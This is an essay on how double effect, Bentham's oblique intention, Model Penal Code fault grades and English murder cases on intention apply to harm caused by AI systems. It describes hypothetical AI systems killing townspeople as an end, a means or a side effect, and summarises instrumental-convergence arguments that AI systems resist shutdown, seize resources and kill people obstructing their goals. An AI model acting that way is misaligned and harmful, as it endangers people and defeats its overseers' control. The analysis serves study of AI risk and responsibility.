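# Double Effect, Oblique Intention and Criminal Mens Rea Applied to Harm from AI

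## Three kinds of harm from AI and three older ways of sorting intention

An artificial intelligence system may seek to harm people, harm them as a means to something else, or harm them as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers drew similar distinctions long before there were computers. The philosophers' best-known tool is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm may sometimes be permissible as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong as an end or a means. Lawyers distinguish direct from oblique intention, and in the United States an influential model statute grades fault as purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. These philosophers and lawyers had human agents in mind, and it is an open question how far their distinctions apply to machines.

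Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant upstream of a small town. It opens a valve, solvent runs into the river that supplies the town's drinking water, and three hundred people die. Investigators reading the system's logs could find any of three explanations. The system may have wanted the residents dead as an end in itself. It may have had orders to expand the plant onto the only flat land, which lay under the town, and killed the residents because they would not sell and an empty town would be easy to buy. Or it may have had an output target and a full waste tank, and the river was the cheapest place to empty the tank. In that third case, its calculation either left out the residents or gave them a weight of zero.

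The deaths the hostile system causes are *harm as an end*, which the agent wants for its own sake. Writers on AI also call this terminal harm. The land-hungry system does *harm as a means*, or instrumental harm, which helps the agent achieve something else. The indifferent system does *harm as a by-product*, also known as incidental harm or a side effect, which results from the agent's action but does not help it achieve its goals. If everyone in the town had survived, the hostile system would have failed, the land-hungry system would still lack its building site, and the indifferent system would have lost nothing.

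"Wanted" is a loose word for a machine, and two technical terms help make it more precise. An *optimizer* is a system that chooses actions by how well they score on some objective, as a chess program does when it looks ahead through the possible moves and plays the one with the best evaluation. A *policy* is the rule, learned or programmed, by which an AI system turns what it observes into actions. Every AI system that acts has a policy, but a policy need not involve scoring. The valve might have opened because training left the system with a habit of opening it whenever the tank gauge passes ninety per cent. If the plant's system is an optimizer, "it wanted the deaths" has a fairly clear meaning, which is that the deaths raised the score. If it has only the habit, it is much harder to say what would make one of the three stories true and the other two false.

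### Harmless goals, harmful means

The sorting entered the literature on AI risk largely through harm as a means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to the example of a chess-playing machine. A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, even if nobody gives it a separate goal of survival, because it plays no chess while switched off.

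The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard vocabulary in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent pursues *final* goals for their own sake and *instrumental* goals because they help with the final ones. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones, including self-preservation, better technology and more resources. Together, the theses imply that even a system that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to gather unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself.

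Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. Hardly anyone has an urge to file a tax return, but people file because it serves almost everyone's goals. An AI system could likewise harm someone because doing so serves its goals, without having any urge to harm.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention with the example of a robot that must fetch coffee. To succeed, the robot has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. Under the paper's definition of intention, the robot intends these instrumental goals. So "instrumental" in AI research means much the same as "as a means" in philosophy.

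In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known line in this literature, that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you". The danger, Yudkowsky added, is that it could find another use for the atoms in people's bodies. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) made the same contrast at more length in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They dismissed a robot rebellion born of resentment as science fiction and thought the more plausible danger was that AIs may want, for other purposes, the scarce resources that people need to live.

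Both versions set aside harm as an end, but "indifference" still covers two kinds of harm. A machine that takes people apart for their atoms is using them, which is harm as a means or something close to it. If a machine takes the sunlight and leaves people to freeze, their deaths are a by-product. Researchers still argue about why an indifferent machine would kill anyone, and their answers depend on which kind of harm they have in mind.

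### Aquinas and the four conditions

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to avoid being killed. Aquinas disagreed, arguing that one act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention", and that what a person intends determines what kind of moral act it is. Someone who kills an attacker while fighting to save their own life therefore acts lawfully, provided they use no more force than they need. However, a private person may not intend to kill the attacker.

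Whether this is already the modern doctrine depends on what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he thought that people intend only their ultimate ends, then the defender may choose the attacker's death as a means to safety, which the modern doctrine forbids. The Jesuit scholar Vicente Alonso defended that reading in 1937. Mangan argues against it in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), pointing out that Aquinas lets a soldier *intend* to kill the enemy so long as the killing serves the common good. The killing is plainly a means, so Aquinas must have thought that people can intend means as well as ends. This seems the better argument, though Mangan admits that the text is not entirely clear.

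The modern statement is much less disputed. In Mangan's formulation, a person may perform an act that they foresee will have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

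The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* includes the standard example of a doctor who gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine. According to the doctrine, the doctor may do so to relieve pain while foreseeing that the drug will hasten death, but may not give the same dose in order to hasten death. Another example contrasts a wartime pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who bombs a factory near civilian homes.

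The doctrine's fourth condition rules out some harms even when they are only side effects, though people often take the doctrine to permit all such harms. The encyclopedia's example is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The death is a side effect, but the treatment is still indefensible. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people who foresee that they will harm others must also try to reduce the harm, even if they have to accept some risk or loss themselves.

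According to an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry, the doctrine also assumes that nobody is aiming at grave harm for its own sake, which almost everyone already agrees is wrong. It contributes a distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, for well-meaning people who cannot achieve a good end without causing some harm.

It is therefore a little surprising that the doctrine, if it applies to machines at all, condemns all three systems in the chemical plant example. The hostile system falls outside the doctrine's subject. The system seeking land fails the second and third conditions, because it aims at the deaths and uses them to get the land. The indifferent system arguably passes the first three, because making chemicals is a neutral activity, the system does not aim at the deaths, and the deaths do not produce the chemicals. It fails the fourth, because no quantity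 of chemicals that a plant could save by dumping its waste is a proportionate reason for three hundred deaths.

### Bentham's stag hunt

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham sought to describe intentions without praising or blaming them. He called a consequence *directly* intentional when the prospect of producing it was part of what led the person to act. A consequence is *obliquely* intentional when the person foresaw it as likely, but the prospect of it was not part of what led them to act. Bentham then divided direct intention in two. A directly intentional consequence is *ultimately* intentional if the prospect of it would have been enough to move the person even if nothing further came of it. It is *mediately* intentional if it attracted the person because of what it would lead to.

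Bentham illustrates the distinctions in the three chemical plant stories with the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel hated the king and shot for the pleasure of destroying him, the death was ultimately intentional. If he shot to plunder the body, it was mediately intentional. If he was shooting at a stag and had no wish to kill the king, but saw that the arrow was as likely to kill one as the other and shot anyway, it was obliquely intentional.

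Bentham added a case in which Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or thought there was no danger of it, so the killing was not intentional in any way. An AI system whose model of the world contains a river but no town would be in the same position.

Lawyers now usually use "oblique intention" more narrowly than Bentham did. For Bentham, it was enough that the result seemed likely. In the modern sense, the person must foresee the result as virtually certain, so Tyrrel's even chance of killing the king would not qualify.

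### The grades of criminal fault

Most serious crimes require a *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind": a mental element in addition to the act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt, replaced a tangle of older terms with four grades. Section 2.02 defines them, and for a result such as a death they come to this:

- A person acts *purposely* if causing the result is their conscious object.
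- A person acts *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- A person acts *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- A person acts *negligently* if they should be aware of such a risk and are not.

Recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do in the same situation.

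These are grades of blame, which H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a note in an online law casebook, ranks from most to least culpable. The Code defines "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. An AI system is none of these, so the grades apply to it only by analogy, though they do apply to the people and companies that build it.

Some researchers think the analogy is worth drawing. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) treats oblique intention as roughly equivalent to the Code's category of knowledge, and argues that algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as a side effect of what they do than by aiming at them. If so, a test that looks only for harmful aims will miss most of those crimes. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) similarly argues that unacceptable outcomes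 can count as unintended side effects under a narrow definition of intent.

### An obvious mapping, and where it already strains

The natural way to line up the vocabularies is to suppose that an agent directly intends its ends and its means and does not directly intend its by-products. Filled in for a death, that gives:

| The death is | Double effect | Bentham | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
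| an end | wrong, and taken for granted as wrong | directly and ultimately intentional | purpose |
| a means | wrong, in the traditional version | directly but mediately intentional | purpose |
| a by-product the agent foresees as certain | permissible if all four conditions hold | obliquely intentional | knowledge |
| a by-product the agent sees as a risk | permissible if all four conditions hold | obliquely intentional if it seemed likely | recklessness, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable |
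| a by-product the agent does not foresee | no verdict | unintentional | negligence, or no fault |

This mapping is only a hypothesis. A bomb planted on an aircraft for the insurance money is a hard case for it, and so is a video recommender that keeps people watching by changing what they like. Even the poisoned town shows one weakness. The AI sorting depends on whether and how the harm serves the agent's goals, while the Code's grades below purpose depend on what the agent was aware of. That is why by-products take up three rows of the table and ends and means share a grade. For a machine, awareness may be harder to establish than the harm's role in its goals. Engineers who wrote the objective can often tell whether deaths would raise the score, but whether the system was "aware" of the town is a question about the inside of a trained network, and it may not be a well-formed question.

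### How much blame, and what comes next

Criminal law mostly grades how blameworthy an agent is for harm it has done. Bostrom instead wants to predict what an agent will do, and he sets moral justification aside because a system could fail every moral standard and still be very powerful.

The three systems can respond differently to the same safeguard. Suppose that after the disaster the town installs a filter that removes the solvent. The indifferent system keeps dumping, but nobody else dies. The hostile system looks for a poison that the filter lets through. The land-hungry system does too, but would stop if the surviving owners sold. In this case the most blameworthy systems are also the ones to fear, so it helps the town to know which kind it is dealing with.

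But if the indifferent system controlled forty plants on forty rivers, it would poison every town where dumping was the cheapest option, whereas a malicious system that targeted one town might leave the other thirty-nine alone. The indifferent system would then kill the most people, despite being the least malicious.

The indifferent system may not stay indifferent. Suppose the survivors skip the filter and go to court to have the plant shut down. They now stand between the system and its output target, so Omohundro's chess argument applies to the plant too. Killing them would be harm as a means, even though nobody has changed the system's goals. Bostrom's pi calculator likewise cooperates with people until it expects more decimals from destroying them. So we can't predict how the system will treat the survivors from a finding that the first three hundred deaths were a by-product.

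## Two bomber pilots: harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Investigators who want to know whether a death was a means or a side effect have to infer this from what the agent did and how it reasoned. Philosophers have mostly studied that problem through two imaginary bomber pilots, an example that comes from a real change in British bombing policy. In June 1940, orders still required bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, Bomber Command was telling crews to aim at the center of a city. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, recounts the change and notes that writers were already connecting it with double effect during the war.

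The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the two-bomber example its best-known form in 1987. Two pilots want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. The strategic bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant. She knows that her bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. She has worried about this a great deal and decided that destroying the plant is worth it. The terror bomber plans to bomb a school because the children's deaths will terrify the population. Philosophers usually stipulate that both bombings kill the same number of children and that the pilots are equally sure the children will die.

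Both pilots know that the children will die, and neither would drop a bomb just to kill children, so they don't differ in foresight or cruelty. The strategic bomber even chooses the deaths in a sense. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, describes a similar choice by someone who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that a hangover may follow. That person chooses a package, aiming at one part and accepting the other. The strategic bomber likewise chooses the ruined plant and the dead children together, but aims only to ruin the plant.

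### Three marks of an intention

Bratman explains aiming by treating intentions as parts of plans. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, outlines his view. A plan starts out sketchy and needs workable details, it has to fit with the person's other plans, and it goes on governing what they do unless they have a special reason to drop it. An agent that intends a result will therefore tend to do three things:

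1. It reasons about how to bring the result about.
2. It rules out other plans that conflict with the result.
3. It adjusts its conduct to secure the result when something goes wrong.

The terror bomber does all three. He has to find out when the school is in session and which bombs will go through its roof. In Bratman's example, the bomber also considers a troop movement that has some military advantage, but realizes that it would alarm the enemy into evacuating the children. He must either reject the troop movement or give up the raid. If his bombs fall short, he has reason to turn around and try again.

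The strategic bomber does the same things for the plant, but she has no need to work out how to kill the children. She would welcome a troop movement that emptied the school, and if a child survives the bombing, her mission has still succeeded.

Philippa Foot (1967) illustrated the third mark with a runaway tram in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver steers away from five men on one track and toward one man on another. If that man finds a foothold on the side of the tunnel, the driver does not jump down and "brain him with a crowbar". Foot contrasts the driver with a judge who frames an innocent man and has him executed to stop a riot. If the man proves hard to hang, the judge must make sure he dies some other way.

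### If the children leave

Suppose the enemy moves the children to the countryside the night before the raid, and both pilots hear about it before takeoff. The strategic bomber still bombs the plant, presumably with relief. The terror bomber has no reason to bomb an empty school. He can cancel the raid, pick another school, or find out where the children went.

But an evacuation could also change the strategic bomber's mind. If the enemy moved the children because it had learned of the raid, it may have moved anti-aircraft guns as well, and she might cancel the raid to avoid them. So a test of what she intends has to isolate the effect of the children's survival on her decision.

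In *Morality and Consequences*, his 1980 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asked whether each pilot would have been more willing to call off the raid if he had expected it to kill no civilians. The terror bomber should answer yes and the strategic bomber no, but Bennett noticed that they will give these answers only if we are careful about what else we ask them to imagine.

If we change only the pilots' belief that the children will die, the terror bomber still believes that his raid will break the enemy's morale, so both pilots fly. If we also change everything they would infer from there being no deaths, both stay at home. The terror bomber infers that morale will hold, and the strategic bomber, who believes that she can't destroy the plant without killing the children, infers that the plant will survive. To separate the pilots, we have to change their beliefs about what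 the deaths would cause but keep their beliefs about what would cause the deaths. The terror bomber then expects no deaths and no panic, so he stays at home, while the strategic bomber expects no deaths and a ruined plant, so she flies.

AI researchers have formalized the opposite counterfactual test, for example in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. It supposes that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, and asks whether the agent would still have reason to act as it did. If not, the agent intended the outcome. Suppose another squadron is certain to kill the same children that night. The terror bomber then has no reason to fly, but the strategic bomber still has a plant to destroy.

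Bennett accepted that the terror bomber intends the deaths and the strategic bomber does not, but he could not see why the difference should matter morally. The strategic bomber also keeps doing things that lead to the children's deaths, such as evading the defenses and repairing her bombsight, for as long as she has a reason to. She may even be glad to hear that many civilians died, because it means her bombs went off in the right place. Bennett considered the objection that only the terror bomber would drop a second bomb on a survivor. He replied that this matters only when a plan might fail, whereas the doctrine of double effect is supposed to hold even when the deaths are certain.

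That is a fair reply to a moral doctrine, but real raids go wrong. Foot also thought uncertainty could not vindicate the doctrine, but she called the distinction "of great importance in an uncertain world". Anyone predicting what an agent will do next has good reason to want to know whether it would drop the second bomb.

The three marks are also limited as a guide to prediction, because they reveal what an agent intends in its current situation and much less about what it would be willing to intend in another. Bratman allowed that the pilots may differ only in the options they have, so the strategic bomber might carry out terror bombing if no other kind were available. Di Nucci argues that if both pilots believe that killing children and destroying munitions would each weaken the enemy, it is puzzling that the terror bomber chooses the children, and that choice may be what we object to.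 If the pilots believe different things, then for all we know the strategic bomber would have bombed the school had she shared the terror bomber's beliefs.

### The man in the cave mouth

Foot's paper also contains a case that is a problem for any such test. A fat man leading a party of potholers, or cave explorers, out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth while floodwater rises behind them. The others have a stick of dynamite. If they blow him up, they might say that they intended only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death. Foot thought this excuse ridiculous, and thought that defenders of double effect would reject it because the man's death is too close to what the potholers were aiming at. But she also saw that these defenders would struggle to say what counts as close.

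An agent can describe its aim so narrowly that a harm closely tied to it no longer counts as intended. This is called the *closeness problem*. It arises even for self-defense, where the doctrine began. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) imagines a person whose only defense against an attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would accept that this person can fire it intending only to incapacitate. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a person is instructed to break into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal they see, and they shoot the zookeeper. Charged with murder, they argue that they intended to kill a mammal and that it was irrelevant to them that the mammal was human.

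Bennett found that even the terror bomber can use the excuse. The bomber needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that the children are dead. But he would have flown even if he had believed that they would all get up again the morning after the surrender. Judged by Bennett's question, he therefore intended their bodies to be "inoperative" for a while, and merely foresaw that the condition would be permanent.

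Bennett thought this conclusion absurd, but the argument that led him to it works well in other cases. For example, a politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December, sure that the union will never re-form but caring only about December. It seems right to say that he intended a month of disorder in the union and merely foresaw its permanent end. Bennett could find no principled way to accept what the test implies about the politician while rejecting what it implies about the terror bomber. He concluded that the idea of intending something as a means was too hard to apply consistently to be relied on in basic moral thinking.

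AI researchers test for intention by supposing that the outcome is guaranteed and checking whether the agent would still act. This helps with only one of these cases. If the children were certain to die anyway, the terror bomber would have no reason to fly, so he does intend their deaths. But if the fat man were certain to die of a heart attack within the minute, his body would still block the exit and the potholers would still light the fuse. By this test, they do not intend his death.

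### Killing as the way to make people look dead

Several philosophers think that Bennett's terror bomber misdescribes his own plan. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, points out that something has to make the children look dead. The bomber could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill them. Killing them is therefore a step toward the surrender, and he intends it as a means. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, makes the same reply, and adds that it doesn't matter that the bomber would be just as happy if his bombs miraculously only knocked people out. That shows he does not want the deaths as an end, but he could still have chosen them as a means.

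Fitzpatrick admits that the bomber can reply that the earlier step was only to hit the children hard enough to make them look dead. Delaney takes a still harder case from the philosopher Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress has only video screens to show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if the screens show explosions. The deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, because the explosions alone produce it. Yet nobody wants to say that the people who drop these weapons are in the same position as the strategic bomber.

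Delaney answers that a rational agent cannot separate two results as close as a nuclear explosion over a city and the deaths of the people in it, so whoever intends the explosion intends the deaths. He supports the idea of "closeness" only with reservations, because he concedes that it is vague and that nobody has replaced it with a precise standard.

The vagueness leaves room for what Delaney calls "backsolving", in which people first decide whether an act was permissible and then sort its effects into intended and foreseen to match. Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on double effect, suggests that people do something like this. He found that we are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when we disapprove of it. In the entry's example, an agent turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower.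 Many of us may want to say that this agent intended the workman's death, but not that someone who turned the same trolley to save five people did.

### Harms that are part of what the agent aims at

Fitzpatrick tries to make closeness precise. On his account, a harm is too close to the intended means to count as a side effect when the means constitutes the harm rather than merely causing it. In the tram case, the tram's change of direction causes a man's death farther down the line, but the two are separate states of affairs. In the cave case, the man's being in small pieces is what his death consists in, so the potholers cannot aim at one without aiming at the other.

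The account does not depend on how likely the harm is, which is an advantage. The strategic bomber can be certain that the children will die, and their deaths will still be a separate result of destroying the plant. But it has several costs:

- It counts some useless harm as intended. Fitzpatrick considers an area bomber who obliterates a whole district to kill one militant. He says that destroying an area consists partly in destroying the people in it, so this bomber cannot claim to aim at one without the other. Yet the civilians' deaths do nothing for the bomber's goal, and in the AI sorting they would be a by-product.
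- It needs an exception for human conventions. A university may have a rule that a failing grade makes a student ineligible for financial aid. A professor who knows the rule and fails the student does not seem to intend the loss of aid, so Fitzpatrick limits his account to natural relations, and requires that the agent know about them.
- It has trouble with delay. Someone cuts an attacker in order to get away, foreseeing that he will bleed to death a day later. His death is no longer the same event as the cut, so the account loses its grip, even though the injury was deliberate.

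Fitzpatrick does not claim to remove every gray area. Johnston's fortress looks difficult for him too, since an explosion in the sky comes just before the deaths below and seems to cause them. If so, his account explains the cave case better than the case of the screens.

### Using people, whatever happens to them

The philosopher Warren Quinn abandoned closeness and revised the doctrine. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), he argued that it should count against an agent that they directly intend to affect someone in a way that will bring that person harm, whether or not they intend the harm. He called this *direct* agency. The agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they come to harm as a result. The terror bomber's agency is direct even if he wants the children only to seem dead, because he admits that he wants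 to bomb them. The same is true of the potholers, who admit that they want to blast the man out of the cave.

Quinn also had a reason for thinking that direct agency is harder to justify. It involves a presumption that the victims are available for the agent's purposes. (He went on to distinguish harming people to remove an obstacle, as the potholers do, from harming them to profit from their involvement, as the terror bomber does.)

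Quinn's distinction, however, also counts as direct agency some acts that the doctrine was supposed to excuse. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade deliberately involves himself in the explosion to shield others. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that his agency is therefore direct, as is that of someone who kills an attacker in self-defense with overwhelming force. Quinn need not condemn either of them, because he holds only that direct agency needs a stronger justification. But his distinction can no longer explain why their acts are permissible.

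Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that Quinn also draws the line in the wrong places. They imagine a bomb in a library, next to some valuable books. In one version, you ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box that holds it, and it kills her once the books are safe. In another, you carry the box across the room yourself, leave it on the table where Mary is working, and run. Quinn's account treats your agency as direct in the first version and indirect in the second, because only the first plan uses Mary, yet the two acts seem equally hard to justify.

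Fischer and colleagues also vary a case that Quinn credits to the philosopher David Lewis, in which enemy leaders see bombs explode over a distant city and conclude that it has been destroyed. In the variant, an optical illusion convinces them instead. The plane produces the illusion as it begins its final approach, and the bombs then drop automatically. The pilot uses the illusion and not the civilians, so on Quinn's account the agency is indirect, even though the pilot kills the city's people to frighten their leaders. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn needs a notion of closeness after all.

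The encyclopedia says that "no clear resolution" of the dispute has emerged, and a later survey, *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, argues that the strongest version of the problem remains unsolved.

### A targeting system in place of the pilot

None of Bratman's three marks requires guilt, feeling or consciousness. Even in people, feelings are a poor guide to intention. A surgeon may view a patient's death as a tragedy, but Fitzpatrick argues that such regret shows only that the death was not an end. Delaney likewise argues that an agent can directly intend harm without desiring it in any ordinary sense.

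Suppose an air force lets an AI system choose its targets, and the system sends aircraft to bomb a plant beside a school. Engineers can check whether it spent any effort on the school's timetable, whether it discarded plans that would have emptied the school, and whether it sent the aircraft back when children survived. They can also simulate the same raid a thousand times with the school empty, which a court-martial cannot do with a pilot. If the system bombs the plant just as readily, the deaths were a by-product. A simpler check of whether the system's estimate of success rises with the number of deaths would mislead them, because the deaths may only be evidence that the bombs hit the plant. Bennett's strategic bomber is glad to hear of casualties for the same reason.

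The closeness problem also arises for AI systems. Suppose a system scores raids by the number of motionless bodies in aerial photographs. It would score just as well if people lay still for the camera and then went home, so if we ask Bennett's question, it doesn't count as intending any deaths. Quinn's approach seems more useful here, since engineers can ask whether the plan needs the people to be there without first settling how the system represents death. They can test this directly with the simulation with the empty school, where this system would lose its score and go elsewhere.

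If engineers find that the deaths beside the plant were a by-product, they can run one more experiment, which follows from Bratman's remark about options. They can remove the plant from the map, leave the school full, and see what the system bombs.

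## The bomb on the insured aircraft: what the law makes of certain side effects

A man hides a bomb in the hold of his aircraft before a passenger flight so that he can collect the insurance on the aircraft. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends law reforms in England and Wales, has used this case to explain oblique intention. Hal Ashton, a computer scientist at University College London, used it in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* to test whether formal definitions of intention can handle it.

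By Bratman's three marks, the owner resembles the strategic bomber, and the deaths are a by-product. He doesn't need to work out how to kill the passengers, he would welcome a change of plan that emptied the cabin, and he wouldn't go looking for survivors. Yet most people would call him a murderer, and few would call the strategic bomber one. Double effect can explain this, because an insurance payment is not a serious enough reason to accept the passengers' deaths. But murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. Judges therefore had to decide whether someone can intend a death that he doesn't want but is sure will happen, and they took almost forty years to settle the question.

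### From "likely" to "virtually certain"

The House of Lords, then the highest court, started with a very wide test. In a case reported in 1961, a driver named Smith tried to avoid arrest by driving off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The Lords held that this was murder because Smith had foreseen death or serious injury as a likely result, and they treated him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed the decision in 1967, and since then the question has been what was actually in the defendant's mind.

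That still left open how likely the death had to seem. In *Hyam*, reported in 1975, a woman made sure that her former lover was not in her rival's house, then set fire to it, and the rival's children died. The trial judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The Lords upheld the conviction by three to two, but one judge in the majority required high probability, another thought probability was enough, and a third would have accepted a "serious risk".

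The Lords narrowed the test in *R v Moloney* (1985). Alistair Moloney, a 22-year-old soldier on leave, stayed up drinking with his stepfather after a family party. They were fond of each other. The stepfather claimed that he could load a shotgun faster than Moloney. Moloney fetched two guns and loaded his first, and his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger. Moloney fired from about six feet away and killed him. He said that he had not aimed the gun and that it was "just a lark". The trial judge, following the standard textbook, told the jury that a man intends a result if he foresees that it will probably happen, whether he wants it or not. The Lords held that foresight and intention are different things, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

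Lord Bridge, who gave the main speech in *Moloney*, suggested that judges could ask juries whether the death was a "natural consequence" of the act. A judge put this question to the jury at the trial of Hancock and Shankland, two striking miners who had pushed a concrete block off a bridge onto a road where a taxi was taking another miner to work. The block hit the taxi and killed the driver. The men said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the miner. The jury convicted them of murder, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. Within a year of *Moloney*, the Lords agreed that the guidance was misleading because it left out probability.

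Soon afterwards, the Court of Appeal heard the case of Nedrick, who had poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. The facts were very close to those of *Hyam*, but the court held that high probability was not enough. It told judges to direct juries that they could infer intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, "barring some unforeseen intervention", and the defendant realized this.

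The Lords approved that direction in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge first gave the jury the *Nedrick* direction, but the next day told them it was enough that Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. Lord Steyn thought this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and hence between murder and manslaughter. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

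Moloney, the two miners and Nedrick were also convicted of manslaughter in the end. So the judges worked out the rule that would make the aircraft owner guilty of murder in cases where it cleared the defendant of murder.

The rule may also exclude from murder some killings that many would like it to include. If a terrorist's bomb kills a member of a bomb disposal team, the terrorist may well not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn accepted this, but pointed out that a judge can give a life sentence for manslaughter.

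### Intention, or only evidence of it

Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which sounds like a definition, but the direction only sets out when a jury may not find intention. It leaves open what they should find when the defendant was certain of the result.

In Matthews and Alleyne (2003), the defendants threw a student who couldn't swim from a bridge into a river, where he drowned. The trial judge told the jury that they *must* find intention if the defendants foresaw death as virtually certain. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong because such foresight was only evidence of intention, but it upheld the convictions because the evidence was so strong. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) takes a similar view in its example of a defendant who pushes someone off a high cliff without intending to kill, and who "may be taken" to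 have intended the death.

Supporters of the evidence view can also cite *Jogee* (2016), in which the UK Supreme Court held that courts had been wrong to convict accomplices of murder because they foresaw that a companion *might* kill. The accomplice had to intend the killing, and foresight was only evidence of that intent. But the case offers limited support, because it concerned foresight of a possible killing by someone else, whereas the bomber is certain that his own bomb will kill.

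*Moloney* itself may leave an exception for certainty. A later commentary, *Woollin*, reads the case as treating foresight only as evidence, except where the defendant foresees the result as a "moral certainty". Lord Bridge's example was a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester, only to escape his pursuers. Manchester is the last place he wants to be, but Lord Bridge thought he clearly intends to go there.

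The evidence view fits the aircraft owner badly. Foresight is usually evidence of an aim because people don't often do things that they know will kill someone unless they want that person dead. But the insurance money fully explains why the owner planted the bomb. If jurors treat his certainty as evidence that he aimed at the deaths, they will reach a conclusion we have stipulated to be false. If they convict him because certainty is enough, they are using a second kind of intention, whatever the judge calls it. Lord Steyn replaced *Nedrick*'s word "infer" with "find", and although he gave clarity as his reason, the change makes more sense if certainty is enough.

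The law professors Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth have both complained that nobody says when a jury that accepts the defendant was certain of the result should still decline to find intention. The Law Commission admitted in 2006 that juries have this discretion and called it "the price of avoiding complexity".

In some cases a jury would want the discretion. The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith discussed a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury and that the fire would kill. If foresight of certain injury always amounts to intention, the father has the state of mind for murder if the child dies. Smith thought that a definition should exclude results that the person is trying to avoid, but even that needs care, because the father is trying to avoid the child's death but accepts the injury. Ashton likewise says that the doctrine of double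 effect is needed to protect surgeons who must do great harm in a risky operation. On this approach, the doctrine shows that the harm was justified, and no longer that the surgeon did not intend it.

A justification defense seems better suited to this than jury discretion, because a jury that is free to find intention or not is likely to decide first whether it approves of the defendant. This is close to what Delaney called "backsolving".

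### Why call it intention at all?

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick went further than any of the judges. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he proposed that, for exact moral and legal discussion, "intention" should cover every consequence a person foresees as certain *or probable*. He argued that we can't escape responsibility for bad consequences we foresee by pleading that we didn't want them.

In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason for the law to treat someone who aims at a death and someone who is certain of causing it alike, which is that in both cases the person's choice determines whether the victim lives. He mentioned Michael Barrett, who was hanged in 1868 for blowing up a prison wall in Clerkenwell to free Irish prisoners. The explosion killed people who lived nearby, and their deaths did nothing to free the prisoners.

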